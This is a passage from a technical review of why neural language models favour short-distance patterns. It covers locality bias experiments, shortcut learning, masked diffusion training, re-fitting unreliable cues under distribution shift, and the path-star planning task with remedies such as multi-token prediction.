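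GPT-2, trained from scratch, came within 1% of the minimum loss on every language, but it took longer on the antilocal ones, and the delay grew with k. Its loss on an antilocal language stayed at the level of random guessing for long stretches, which never happened with the controls. The gap between the antilocal languages and the controls was largest in the first 5,000 training steps.

DeBERTa-v3, another transformer, showed little or no such delay. It is a masked language model, so it learns to fill in hidden tokens (15% of all tokens in this experiment) using the text on both sides. It learned somewhat more slowly as k grew, but the slowdown was about the same on the controls, probably because a higher k means more generators to learn. McInnerney and colleagues suggest that GPT-2's delay may come from predicting strictly from left to right. But DeBERTa-v3 also keeps position and content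 information separate in all its layers, while GPT-2 adds the two together at the start. The way a network represents position matters here, since two older masked models, BERT and RoBERTa, failed to learn these languages at all. Settling the question would require comparing two models that differ only in their training objective.

The languages aren't perfectly matched either, because the dependencies cross one another only in the antilocal sentences. The largest distance in the experiment, nine symbols, is also short by the standards of real text. Still, the experiment removes the imbalance between short and long dependencies that makes natural text hard to interpret, and GPT-2 remained slower.

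*Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models* (Someya, Svete and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, did find an effect on final performance. It started with about 5 million tokens of newspaper English and rearranged the words of each sentence by fixed rules, such as reversing the sentence or shuffling words within short windows, to make 124 versions of the corpus, including the original. Each rearrangement can be undone exactly, so an ideal predictor would have the same average loss on every version. But the rearrangements change the local entropy, which is the uncertainty about the next symbol given only the last few. With three symbols of context, local entropy was more than 50% higher after a full shuffle than in the original text.

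Both a transformer and a recurrent network had a higher final loss on versions with higher local entropy. Local entropy measured with three symbols of context accounted for about 92% of the variation in final loss between versions, for both kinds of network. Someya and colleagues found the same tendency in artificial languages generated by random finite-state machines.

McInnerney and colleagues suggest that earlier results of this kind may reflect the mix of dependency lengths in natural text, where short ones greatly outnumber long ones. The amount of training may also explain part of the disagreement. GPT-2 trained on about 80 million symbols of a very simple language, for up to four passes, while Someya and colleagues' networks trained on 5 million tokens of something close to English. If a network learns one version more slowly and the data run out, it finishes with a higher loss on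 that version. The full shuffle is also harder for a reason that has little to do with distance, because the network has to handle a different rearrangement for each sentence length. Someya and colleagues call their evidence correlational. So far, the effect on learning speed seems well supported, at least for left-to-right models, but an effect on what a model can eventually learn does not.

### Predictive features and available features

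In an antilocal language, a letter nine places back is exactly as reliable a guide as the adjacent letter in the control, but GPT-2 takes longer to learn to use it. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) describes this kind of difference by separating a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the right answer, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

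Their experiments vary a feature's availability and its reliability independently. Each example belongs to one of two classes and has two hidden features, a core feature that indicates the class correctly 90% of the time and a shortcut feature that is at most as reliable. The network receives a list of 100 numbers, to which each feature contributes along its own random direction. Multiplying one feature's contribution by a constant makes it more available but no more informative, much as recording a length in millimetres instead of metres gives a larger number for the same length.

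Even the best possible classifier relies partly on the shortcut, because the two features are correlated. Hermann and colleagues therefore define shortcut bias as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus that classifier's reliance on it. When both features were equally predictive, networks with hidden layers favoured the more available one. If the difference in scale was large enough, they favoured it even when it was less predictive. The bias grew with the number of layers.

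Linear models showed almost no bias, but a single hidden layer with a common nonlinear function (ReLU or tanh) was enough to create one. Hermann and colleagues also derived this result mathematically by approximating very wide networks as a fixed kernel, a function that measures the similarity between inputs. Let a be a feature's scale and μ the distance of each class's average from zero on that feature, in standard deviations. A ReLU network is biased toward the more available feature when that feature has the larger product aμ. Predictivities of 85% and 90% correspond to μ of about 1.04 and 1.28, so the bias favours the less predictive feature once its scale is more than about 1.24 times the other's. The formula gives the direction of the bias but not its size, which may be very small near this threshold.

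It would be a mistake to conclude that linear models are safe. The derivation assumes that examples of the same class vary little. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, dropped this assumption and considered training sets in which most examples contain the shortcut. In their simplest case, where the averages of the different groups of examples point in perpendicular directions, a linear network gives the direction of each group a weight of

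w = πm / (V + πm²)

where π is the group's share of the data, m is the distance of its average from zero, and V is the average variance within groups. Take m = 1 and compare a group with 45% of the data to one with 5%. If V = 0, both get a weight of 1. If V = 0.1, the large group gets 0.82 and the small one 0.33, even after training has finished. The network also learns the large group's direction faster, since the rate of learning is proportional to V + πm², which is 0.55 for the large group and 0.15 for the small one. So a pattern can come first merely because most examples contain it, with no nonlinear layer involved.

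Both studies concern classification, mostly of images and made-up vectors, so applying them to distance in text takes some extrapolation. The part about majorities carries over fairly naturally, because sentences in which the nearest noun agrees with the verb far outnumber those in which it doesn't, such as "The keys to the cabinet are". How availability applies to text is less obvious. Nearer tokens are plausibly more available to a recurrent network, which has to carry information forward one token at a time. A transformer doesn't, but it still has to learn which position to attend to. The previous token is always in the same place relative to the prediction, while finding the subject of a verb requires some analysis of the sentence. Availability therefore depends on the network, which fits the finding that GPT-2 was slower on the antilocal languages and DeBERTa-v3 wasn't.

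### Masked diffusion models

If predicting from left to right causes some of the locality bias, a model trained another way, such as a masked diffusion language model, might have less of it. In training, the model predicts hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides, and the share of tokens hidden varies randomly from almost none to almost all. To generate text, it starts with a fully hidden passage and fills it in over several steps.

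Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues (2026), in *Masks Can Be Distracting*, tested two such models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. The model had to work out a rule from examples, such as picking the adjective from "knit", "quirky" and "persuade", and apply it to a new question. Each prompt had 10 relevant examples in one block and 40 distracting examples that followed a different rule. Both models were most accurate when the relevant block came immediately before the question, and accuracy fell steadily as the block moved away. Piskorz and colleagues then moved the question itself to other places in the prompt. Accuracy was again highest with the relevant examples nearby, so the models were favouring text near the hidden answer and not simply the end of the prompt. (Dream also did better with the relevant examples to the left of the question. Its developers had started from the weights of a left-to-right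 model, which may be why.)

Piskorz and colleagues hypothesise that the weighting in the loss is one reason training learns short-distance patterns first. If the share of hidden tokens is p, the training objective multiplies the loss on each hidden token by 1/p, so a prediction made with 10% of the text hidden counts nine times as much as one made with 90% hidden. When little of the text is hidden, the neighbouring tokens are usually visible and often enough to make the prediction, much as a short memory is often enough for next-token prediction.

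The hypothesis needs a qualification, because weighting each prediction by 1/p, where p is the fraction of tokens hidden, gives every level of masking the same total weight. Each prediction counts nine times as much in a passage with 10% of its tokens hidden as in one with 90% hidden, but there are only a ninth as many predictions. The weighting therefore stops heavily masked text from dominating without making lightly masked text dominate instead. Averaged over all levels, at least one of the two adjacent tokens is visible for two thirds of the weighted predictions. That is a good deal of local evidence, but less than a left-to-right model gets, since it always sees the previous token. The concentration of information in nearby text may be enough to produce the bias under either objective.

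That concentration also seems to make these models slow to train. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Accelerating the Training of Masked Diffusion Language Models*, cite estimates that masked diffusion models need about 16 times as much computation as left-to-right models to reach the same loss. Missing neighbours seem to slow training more than the variety of orders in which the model has to be able to fill in a text. Hong and colleagues trained three models that predict one token at a time: one from left to right, one in a single random order fixed throughout training, and one in a new random order each time. The model with the fixed random order did not have to learn many orders, but it still often had to predict a token without its neighbours. It did no better than the model with changing orders, and both did far worse than the left-to-right model.

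Hong and colleagues then found waste at both extremes of masking. With everything hidden, a model can do no better than predict each token's overall frequency. Their model learned to do that within the first 10,000 of its 1 million training steps, and it learned nothing from further examples of this kind. With almost everything visible, most of the visible text hardly affects what the model learns. They measured this by hiding eight extra tokens around a target and comparing the gradients, the directions in which training would adjust the weights, before and after. The two gradients had a cosine similarity (1 means the same direction) of only 0.108 when the eight tokens were within 4 positions of the target, but 0.935 when they were scattered within 128 positions.

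The proposed remedy is to train mostly on passages with about half the tokens hidden, and to drop the 1/p weighting. Models trained this way reached the standard method's final loss 3.86 times as fast on a benchmark of short news sentences packed into longer sequences, 2.32 times as fast on the same sentences unpacked, and 1.78 times as fast on web pages. Giving half-masked passages more weight in the loss, without training on more of them, produced no speed-up.

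## When a local rule transfers to new data and when it fails

Networks tend to learn short-distance patterns first, and they may keep relying on them when the data change. A local cue helps on new data as long as its relation to the answer holds. It does harm when that relation weakens and the model still gives the cue as much weight as before. A cue that no longer helps predict the answer does little harm if the model has better evidence and gives that evidence enough weight.

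### Two cues for one verb

Suppose a model completing "The keys to the cabinet ..." has two cues to the verb's number: the nearest noun, and its own reading of which noun is the subject. In training, the nearest noun gives the right number 95% of the time. This roughly matches real text. Linzen (2018), in *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?*, reports that 95% of subject-verb pairs in Wikipedia have no attractor between them, so the nearest noun has the same number as the subject. The model's reading of the subject is right only 90% of the time, perhaps because training has provided less evidence for the longer dependency. Suppose also that singular and plural verbs are equally common and that the two cues err independently.

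The best way to combine such cues is to add their log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that a cue is right. The log-odds are 2.94 for the noun and 2.20 for the subject reading. When the cues agree, the total of 5.14 corresponds to 99.4% confidence. When they disagree, the noun's log-odds are higher by about 0.75, which corresponds to 68% confidence in the noun. The combined decision therefore always follows the nearest noun and is right 95% of the time.

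So the subject reading never changes a decision. It still lowers the average training loss from 0.20 nats with the noun alone to 0.12 with both cues, because the model's predictions are less confident when the cues disagree.

Now move the model to text where the nearest noun is right only 50% of the time. The model still follows the noun, so its accuracy falls to 50%, while the subject reading alone would have kept 90%. The break-even point for accuracy is a noun that is right 90% of the time. The subject reading alone would have a loss of 0.33 nats in every row of this table:

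| Nearest noun right in the new text | Accuracy with both cues | Loss with both cues (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (as in training) | 95% | 0.12 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.19 |
| 81% | 81% | 0.33 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.79 |

The local cue stops improving accuracy and stops lowering loss at different levels of reliability. For example, if the noun predicts the correct form 85% of the time, the cue reduces the model's accuracy but still lowers its loss, so someone who watched only the loss would think the cue was helping. At 50%, the loss is even higher than the 0.69 nats of a model that gives each form half the probability, because the model using the cue is often confident and wrong.

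If more training had instead raised the subject reading's accuracy to 98% before the text changed, its log-odds would be 3.89, higher than the noun's, and the model would follow the subject whenever the cues disagreed. The model's accuracy would then stay at 98% however unreliable the noun became, but the noun would still distort its confidence. If the noun were right 50% of the time, the loss would be 0.24 nats, compared with 0.10 for the subject reading alone.

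Something like this shift happens within real training runs. Michaelov and Arnett followed models of 14 to 410 million parameters through training, with ten runs of each size, and tracked each kind of sentence separately. At first the models nearly always preferred "is" to "are", which is the more common word. Between about 128 and 512 training steps, their accuracy rose sharply on plural subjects with a plural noun before the verb and fell sharply on singular subjects with a plural noun there, which is what one would expect if the models had started to go by the preceding noun. After that, accuracy improved on all kinds of sentence. The average over all sentences rose fairly smoothly from about step 256 and showed none of this. (The analysis was exploratory, and the pattern was less stable in the smaller models.)

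Training on ordinary text gives a model little reason to learn more than the local rule, because that rule usually works. Linzen describes a test on Russian sentences in which a model that could see only the last four words chose the right verb form 91.5% of the time, compared with 96.1% for a recurrent network with access to the whole sentence. The two differ most on hard cases. Larger recurrent networks still made about ten times as many errors with four attractors as with none, but only 0.25% of the subject-verb pairs in Wikipedia have three or more attractors.

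### Counting ones

The local rule fails to transfer in agreement tasks, but in other tasks it transfers, and the model fails because it has learned something else. One example is the earlier task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. A network can solve it by counting all the ones at once or by updating a running bit.

Liu and colleagues trained transformers on this task and 18 others like it, and the best of 20 runs got over 99% accuracy on each when the test strings came from the same distribution as the training strings. To test other distributions, they used training strings of 40 symbols, with zeros and ones equally likely, and test strings with 5% to 95% ones. Accuracy fell sharply as the share of ones moved away from 50%. They also tested strings of up to 128 symbols, and accuracy fell sharply beyond 40. A recurrent network made no mistakes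 on any of these tests.

Liu and colleagues suspected that the transformers were counting the ones. A network that counts must still classify each total as odd or even, and in their theoretical construction it memorises the answer for each total. A random string of 40 symbols has 20 ones on average. Only about one in 11 million such strings has 36 or more, and their training runs used at most 5 million strings. Test strings with 90% ones have 36 ones on average, so the network has to classify totals that were probably absent from its training data. The results fit this explanation, since accuracy was lower for totals that were rarer in training.

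The networks did worse on low totals than on high ones, which rarity alone does not seem to explain. Liu and colleagues suggest that the networks had also learned a link between the count and the position in the string. The networks give an answer after every symbol, so low counts in training mostly occurred near the beginning. Randomly shifting the position numbers during training greatly improved accuracy on low totals.

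The remedy was to have the network write out the running bit after each symbol and to make attention favour recent positions. The written bits alone didn't help with longer strings, because a network can still count without using them. Liu and colleagues wouldn't expect the attention bias alone to help either, because without the written bits the answer depends equally on every symbol in the string. With both changes, the transformer's accuracy stayed perfect when the string length or the share of ones changed.

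This rule transfers because it uses only four combinations of previous bit and current symbol, all of which are common in the training strings. Longer strings and strings with more ones contain the same four combinations in different proportions. The count of ones, in contrast, takes new values as soon as the strings get longer. However, the local rule is slower than counting all the ones at once.

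Liu and colleagues proved that transformers with few layers can exactly represent any machine with a fixed number of states, so these failures occur even though a correct solution exists. Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, used C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting, to work out on which of these tasks transformers generalise to longer strings. Earlier work had shown that transformers can do so on any task that C-RASP can express, and experiments suggest that they fail on the rest. A C-RASP program can determine whether a string has more *a*'s than *b*'s, but not whether the number of ones is odd, or which of two symbols came last when other symbols can come in between.

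It is hard to tell by eye whether a task is in C-RASP. Two examples from Yang, Veseli and colleagues are the set of strings made from the blocks *ab* and *bbaa* and the set made from *ab* and *aabb*. The two sets look almost alike, but transformers trained on strings of up to 50 letters performed very differently on them when tested on strings of up to 150. The researchers also provide an algorithm that decides whether a given task of this type is in C-RASP.

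These results are about transformers that answer without writing out intermediate steps, but writing out the steps does not remove the limits entirely. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) proves that one-layer transformers can learn to track a state through written steps for two classes of task. It also proves that the task's algebraic structure determines how far they can generalise to problems longer than those in training.

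### When the harmful cue is far away

A model that writes out its steps can read all of them, including those irrelevant to its current step. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) examine whether a model learns a better rule if it can't see the irrelevant ones.

Two small six-layer transformers learned to evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. In this example, doubling gives 4, squaring gives 16, which becomes 6, and adding 1 gives 7. One transformer learned from the complete written record of each calculation. The other, the recursive model, opened a new context for each subproblem, containing only that subproblem, and passed only the answer back. Both learned from the same calculations with the same correct answers.

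One theory assumes that a learner picks the shortest rule that fits the training data. In this theory, a shortcut is a rule that fits the training data and is shorter than the intended rule. For example, a learner might be trained to recognise strings of one or more zeros followed by the same number of ones, using all strings of up to four symbols. Only 01 and 0011 qualify. The rule "accept 01 and 0011, reject everything else" is right on every training string and may well be shorter than a rule that compares the two halves, but it wrongly rejects 000111.

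In the written calculations, the recursive model sees only part of the full text when it makes its next prediction. Suppose the right answer depends only on this visible part. A rule is called invariant if its answer also depends only on the visible part. An invariant rule that fits the training data is then right on every new text whose visible part appeared in training. The recursive model is invariant by construction, since it never sees the rest of the text. The guarantee doesn't extend to new subproblems, whose visible parts did not appear in training.

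The main theorem concerns the model that reads everything. If this model finds a rule that fits the training data and is shorter than any rule that fits them from the visible part alone, its rule cannot be invariant. An invariant rule would give the same answers when applied only to the visible part, so it would also fit the training data from that part alone, but no rule that short can do so. So for at least one training example, the model solves a subproblem correctly in the middle of a long calculation but gets the same subproblem wrong when it stands alone.

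The proof also shows that failure is no longer guaranteed if the training data already contain every subproblem on its own. The model's rule then has to fit those subproblems too, so it can't be shorter than the shortest local rule. The model might still fail, because it could pick an equally short rule that depends on the surrounding text.

Real training doesn't search for the shortest rule, so experiments are needed to check how trained models generalise. With enough data, both models came close to perfect accuracy on new expressions of the same kind as the training ones. Yang, Li and colleagues also trained both models only on calculations shorter than 595 tokens and tested them on longer ones. On calculations 1.25 to 1.5 times that length, the recursive model was right 99.3% of the time and the full-record model 24.5%. Beyond five times that length, the figures were 76.4% and 9.7%, and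 guessing a digit would give about 10%. The recursive model's accuracy fell where some of the subproblems were longer than any in training.

They also planted shortcuts in the training data, because long calculations may be difficult for other reasons. In one case, a value from deep inside the calculation always equalled the final answer in training but no longer did in the test. The full-record model gave that value as its answer in 92.7% of test cases and was right in 7.0%, while the recursive model was right in 87.3%. In another, the cue was whether the answer's position in the record was odd or even. Over six such set-ups, the full-record model followed the planted cue 70% to 99% of the time, and its accuracy was at most 14.7%, while the recursive model's was at least 86%.

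The recursive model's success is unsurprising because Yang, Li and colleagues hid the planted cues from it. The more informative result is how consistently the other model relied on the cue, even though they had proved that a transformer reading the full record can represent the correct rule with only a small overhead. Restricting a model's input also worked so well because the calculations were already divided into subproblems, each containing everything needed to solve it. Text is rarely divided this way. In "The keys to the cabinet are", a window of the last two words before the verb would keep "cabinet" but hide "keys", the noun that determines the verb's form.

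### Irrelevant cues and necessary ones

Hiding a cue is safe only if the answer doesn't depend on it. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, point out that people call features spurious whether or not the answer depends on them. The director's name helps a model predict whether a film review is positive, because famous directors tend to get good reviews, but the name is irrelevant to the answer, since replacing "Spielberg" with another name doesn't make a review any less positive. When a model has to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, the word "not" can be necessary but insufficient. Models learn to associate "not" with contradiction, which often misleads them. But if the first sentence describes a sum that grows over time and the second is "The differential will not grow", a model that can't see the "not" can't tell that they contradict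 each other.

Joshi and colleagues define both properties through changes to the text. The probability of necessity is the chance that the correct label would change if something else replaced the feature. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would produce the label in question. An irrelevant feature scores low on both, while "not" scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency. They measure how spurious a feature is as one minus its probability of sufficiency. They acknowledge that this makes nearly every word spurious to some degree, because context can change the effect of almost any word. The necessity score is therefore more useful for deciding how a model should treat a feature.

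A feature can be necessary in one sentence and not in another. Changing the number of the noun nearest the verb changes the verb's form in "the kids play" but not in "the keys to the cabinet are". Averaged over ordinary text, the nearest noun looks necessary, and a model that ignored it would do badly. The model has to learn to tell from the other words whether the nearest noun is the subject.

This affects a common remedy, balancing the training data so that a feature no longer predicts the label. Joshi and colleagues tried this with RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model, on pairs of sentences. In one experiment, the feature was an irrelevant "!!" at the end of the second sentence. Training only on pairs with the "!!", or only on pairs without it, had little effect on how well the model did on the other kind. In another experiment, the feature was a high overlap in words between the two sentences.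 A model trained only on balanced pairs with high overlap did badly on pairs with low overlap, especially when the first sentence implied the second, even though overlap had not predicted the label in training.

This is probably because the two groups require different knowledge. With high overlap, the answer may depend on whether "the whole week" means the same as "the entire week". With low overlap, it may depend on the fact that northern Canada is cold. Balancing the data removes a misleading correlation but doesn't teach the model the knowledge required for the other group. Erasing word overlap from the model's internal representation was even worse and substantially reduced its accuracy, while erasing "!!" did not.

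It is also harder to measure how much a necessary feature misleads a model. A tester can change an irrelevant feature and check that the answer stays the same, but changing a necessary one ought to change the answer. The tester therefore has to keep the feature and change the rest of the sentence, which can introduce other difficulties. Joshi and colleagues tested RoBERTa-large on sentence pairs with high overlap where the first sentence did not imply the second. The model got 56.2% right on a purpose-built test set and 93.6% on similar pairs from the dataset it had been trained on. The purpose-built set has many constructions that are rare in the training dataset, such as sentences with "probably", so overlap probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

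### Re-fitting a cue in new data

One can also keep a cue that has become less reliable and give it a new weight. This is routine with labelled examples from the new data. Eastwood, Singh and colleagues show how to do it without those labels in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023). They call a feature stable if the probability of each label given that feature is the same in every domain (source of data) under consideration, and unstable if it varies. They use the stable feature to assign provisional labels in the new domain, then use those labels to estimate how much weight to give the unstable feature there.

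In the agreement example, let the subject reading be the stable feature, still right 90% of the time, and let q be the unknown reliability of the nearest noun in the new text. The two cues give the same number when both are right or both are wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the share of sentences where they agree is

a = 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q

One can measure a without knowing a single correct verb, and solve for q:

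q = (a − 0.1)/0.8

In the training text the cues agree 86% of the time, which gives back the original 95%. If they agree only 50% of the time in the new text, then q is 50%, the noun's log-odds are zero, and the model should ignore it. Accuracy returns to 90%. If they agree only 14% of the time, q is 5%, and the noun is informative again, in reverse. A model that chose the opposite of the noun's number would be right 95% of the time, more often than the subject reading that taught it to do so. (Eastwood and colleagues use the stable predictor's probabilities in place of yes-or-no readings, but the correction has the same form. They then add the log-odds of the two cues, with an adjustment if one label is more common than the other.)

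Eastwood and colleagues fit the unstable feature to the provisional labels on its own, then combine it with the stable feature. A combined model trained directly on these labels would learn to ignore the unstable feature, because the labels came from the stable feature, which already predicts them perfectly.

In a test on artificial data, a stable feature matched the label 75% of the time in every domain. An unstable feature matched it 95% and 70% of the time in the two training domains, but only 10% of the time in the test domain. Ordinary training gave 9.9% accuracy in the test domain, and an existing method that used only the stable feature gave 74.9%. Re-fitting the unstable feature gave 89.2%, close to the best possible 90%. When the ordinary model supplied the provisional labels for its own re-fitting, its accuracy stayed at 9.9%, so the labels must come from a stable source. The gains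 were smaller on realistic images. Accuracy on sketches rose from 69.7% to 71.8%, and all the methods did about equally well on a set of medical images.

The method needs a stable feature that gives accurate probabilities. Someone must already have identified this feature, usually by comparing several training domains. In theory, the method also needs the two features to be independent once the label is known. But it did well on one artificial dataset that broke this condition, and Eastwood and colleagues could only partly explain why.

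For agreement, independence is doubtful, because an attractor can also interfere with the model's reading of the subject. Suppose the noun is right half the time in the new text, and the subject reading is always right when the noun is right but only 80% of the time when the noun is wrong. The subject reading is then right 90% of the time. But the two cues agree in 60% of sentences, so the formula estimates the noun's reliability at 62.5% instead of the true 50%. This estimate is too low for the noun to outweigh the subject reading, but it makes the model too confident when both cues are wrong.

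## How next-token training can hide the need to plan

The nearest-noun rule causes trouble because it is sometimes wrong, but a local rule can do harm even if it is never wrong. It can predict most of an answer so easily that the model gets too little training on the rest. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a small task in which ordinary next-token training fails for this reason.

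### The path-star task

Several arms lead out from one start node. The model gets the whole graph, the start node and a goal at the end of one arm, and it has to write out that arm. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, gives an example with three arms:

- 4 → 9 → 1 → 3
- 4 → 8 → 2 → 7
- 4 → 5 → 10 → 6

The prompt lists the nine edges in random order, followed by the start and the goal:

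2 7 | 4 5 | 8 2 | 1 3 | 10 6 | 4 9 | 5 10 | 9 1 | 4 8 | / 4 7 =

The right answer is 4 8 2 7. Every graph in an experiment has the same shape, but the node numbers and edge order change each time, so a model can't just memorise answers.

The only choice is the first step, from 4 to 8. Working forwards, one has to follow all three arms to see which reaches 7. Working backwards is easier because there are no choices. The only edge that ends in 7 is "2 7", the only edge that ends in 2 is "8 2", and 8 is next to the start.

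Under teacher forcing, however, the model receives the correct earlier nodes when it learns to predict the next one. Given "4 8", it can predict the 2 just by finding the edge that begins with 8. It can then predict the 7 by finding the edge that begins with 2. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after the horse that needed its handler's cues, because the model depends on a teacher to supply the previous node. The cheat doesn't work for the 8, because three edges begin with 4.

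On a graph with three arms, a model that guesses the arm and then follows the edges has a loss of ln 3, or 1.10 nats, at the first step and almost none after that. With two arms of 20 nodes each, the first-step loss is 0.69 nats, which averages to only 0.035 nats per token over the whole path, even though half the answers are wrong.

The cheat is local in the output, where it uses only the node written just before, but the edge it looks up may be anywhere in the prompt. In the example, the 2 in "8 2" is 26 tokens before the 2 that the model must predict. With 20 arms of five nodes, the list of edges takes up 240 tokens, so a model that saw only the last few tokens couldn't use the cheat. The cheat and the backward solution both search the whole list, but the cheat needs only one lookup, while the backward solution needs several, each of which depends on the one before.

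### What the easy predictions take away

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three models on 200,000 examples each: a 12-layer transformer starting from random weights, the pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, a recurrent model. On new graphs of the same shape, accuracy was about one over the number of arms, which is what guessing would give. To check for the cheat, they supplied a random neighbour of the start as the first step. The models then followed that arm to its end at least 95% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal. (The exception was graphs with 20 arms, where the models struggled to fit even the training data.)

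The models fail even on the distribution they trained on, where a model using an ordinary shortcut would do well. They fail because they never learn to choose the arm, although their edge lookup gives the right next node whenever the previous one is right.

The later nodes could have helped models learn to trace the path back from the goal. Without the cheat, a model would have to predict the 2 by going back one step from the goal and the 8 by going back two, so it could learn the shorter trace first and then extend it. Once it learns the cheat, its loss on the 2 is close to zero, so that token no longer trains it to trace back. Only the first step still does, and there the loss doesn't improve until the whole trace is right.

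Suppose a network could use any of ten operations at each of four steps, which makes 10,000 combinations. If only one of them works, a wrong combination doesn't show how close it is to the right one. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue, without a full proof, that under assumptions like these the search grows exponentially with the number of steps. They acknowledge a gap in the argument for their own task, where every backward step is the same operation, so a network biased towards repeating one operation would have only ten options to try. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) provides another argument. As Frydenlund explains, it shows how to write the odd-or-even problem for strings of zeros and ones as a path-star problem with only the first step as output. Predicting the first step alone is therefore at least as hard in general as the odd-or-even problem, which is known to be difficult for transformers.

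Bachmann and Nagarajan also trained GPT-2 Large to output only the first step, which leaves nothing to cheat on. It still did no better than guessing. The cheat therefore doesn't seem to interfere with learning the first step directly; it just takes away the help that the other nodes would have given. (A local component can deprive a long-term memory of training in a similar way, and so can copied actions in control.)

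More examples don't remove the problem, because no path-star example contradicts the edge lookup, whereas ordinary text includes sentences, like the one about the keys, that contradict the nearest-noun rule. The backward solution would still have a lower loss because it also gets the first step right, but the data give the model no way to learn it gradually. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, found that next-token training stayed at 50% accuracy on graphs with two arms of five nodes, whatever the size of the training set. Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, used up to 50 million examples, 250 times as many as Bachmann and Nagarajan, and training on the answers alone still failed.

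It is easy to confuse this failure with errors that accumulate during generation. If a model gets each token wrong 1% of the time, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is about 87%. That argument assumes a good next-token predictor that occasionally slips. In the path-star task, the predictor is bad at one particular token, and the error is there from the first step. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied the correct first step, accuracy on the rest barely fell, even on paths of length 40. The two problems also need different solutions. A program that detects slips and backs up can help with accumulated errors, but it can't supply a plan that the model never learned. (Here it could check whether the arm ends at the goal and try again, but with ten two-way choices in a row, a guesser would need about a thousand attempts.)

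### Hiding the answer, or reversing it

If the cheat relies on seeing the earlier nodes, one remedy is to hide them. Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced every answer token in the input with the same placeholder, so that the model had to predict the whole arm from the prompt. In a separate experiment, they kept teacher forcing but had the model write the arm backwards, starting from the goal. These are the results for GPT-2 Large, as the percentage of completely correct answers (or of correct first steps, where the model had to output only that):

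| Arms × nodes per arm | Guessing | Ordinary training | First step only | Earlier nodes hidden | Arm written backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 5 | 50 | 48.9 | 50.2 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 × 20 | 50 | 49.2 | 50.4 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 5 × 5 | 20 | 19.4 | 18.9 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 × 5 | 10 | 10.3 | 10.4 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 × 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

Hiding the nodes either worked well or failed completely. When it failed, the model usually couldn't fit even its training data, because it could no longer make the easy predictions and hadn't learned anything in their place. The small transformer succeeded only on the smallest graphs, and Mamba didn't succeed on any. When hiding worked, the model learned the nodes nearest the goal first, as expected if it was building up the backward trace one step at a time.

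Writing the arm backwards worked in almost every case. It uses the same kind of single-edge lookup as the cheat, but here the intended rule is itself one that depends on the previous output token. This approach requires someone to know in advance that backwards is the easy direction.

### Training on more than the next token

In multi-token prediction, the model has several output layers that share one network, and each predicts a token a different distance ahead. Huang and colleagues trained models this way but generated text using only the next-token output. On the graphs with two arms of five nodes, models trained to predict one extra token reached 100% accuracy with 500,000 training examples.

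Their explanation is easiest to follow on a graph with the edges 3→7, 6→0, 7→2 and 3→6. The goal is 0 and the start is 3, so the answer is 3 6 0. In their format, the goal comes just before the start at the end of the prompt:

3 7 6 0 7 2 3 6 0 3

At the final 3, the next-token output has to predict 6 and the extra output has to predict 0. The extra prediction is easy because the 0 is always one place back, so the first layer learns to attend to the previous token. This also helps inside the list, where the token before the 0 in "6 0" is the 6. The second layer can then find the goal in the list and read off the node that the first layer has copied there, so attending one place back becomes part of the long-range solution.

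Huang and colleagues analyse a heavily simplified two-layer network that learns one layer at a time, on graphs with only one node between start and goal. With next-token training, the second layer initially spreads its attention evenly over the prompt, and they prove that the gradient then pushes the first layer away from attending to the previous position. Bachmann and Nagarajan expected ordinary training to handle arms that short, so the proof may not explain what happens in a full transformer. However, Huang and colleagues found similar attention patterns in an eight-layer transformer trained with multi-token prediction on graphs with five arms.

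They also tested a tree in which every node on the path to the goal branches. This prevents the cheat, because the model can't look up the next node from the previous one. Next-token training improved with more data and larger models, but multi-token prediction was still better in most settings, so its advantage doesn't come only from blocking the cheat. On 3-SAT, where the model must assign true or false to each variable to make a logical formula true, accuracy rose from 10.4% with next-token training to 28.2% with one extra token and 87.5% with six. On Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic, six extra tokens raised accuracy only from 60.3% to 64.9%.

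Other methods change the network or its computation. *The Belief State Transformer* adds a second encoder that reads the text after a gap, and trains the model to predict both the first and last tokens in the gap. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) let the model run several steps ahead internally before it outputs a token, and train those steps on the tokens that follow. They report substantial gains on mazes, Sudoku and a logical reasoning task.

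*Looking beyond the next token* (Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) changes the training text but keeps the same network and next-token loss. In about half of the examples, the method inserts a later part of the sequence early, between two special markers. In the three-arm graph, the answer 4 8 2 7 might become 4, then 2 between markers, then 8 2 7. This breaks the backward trace into single lookups, because the model has to go back one step from the goal to predict the inserted 2, then one step from the 2 to predict the 8.

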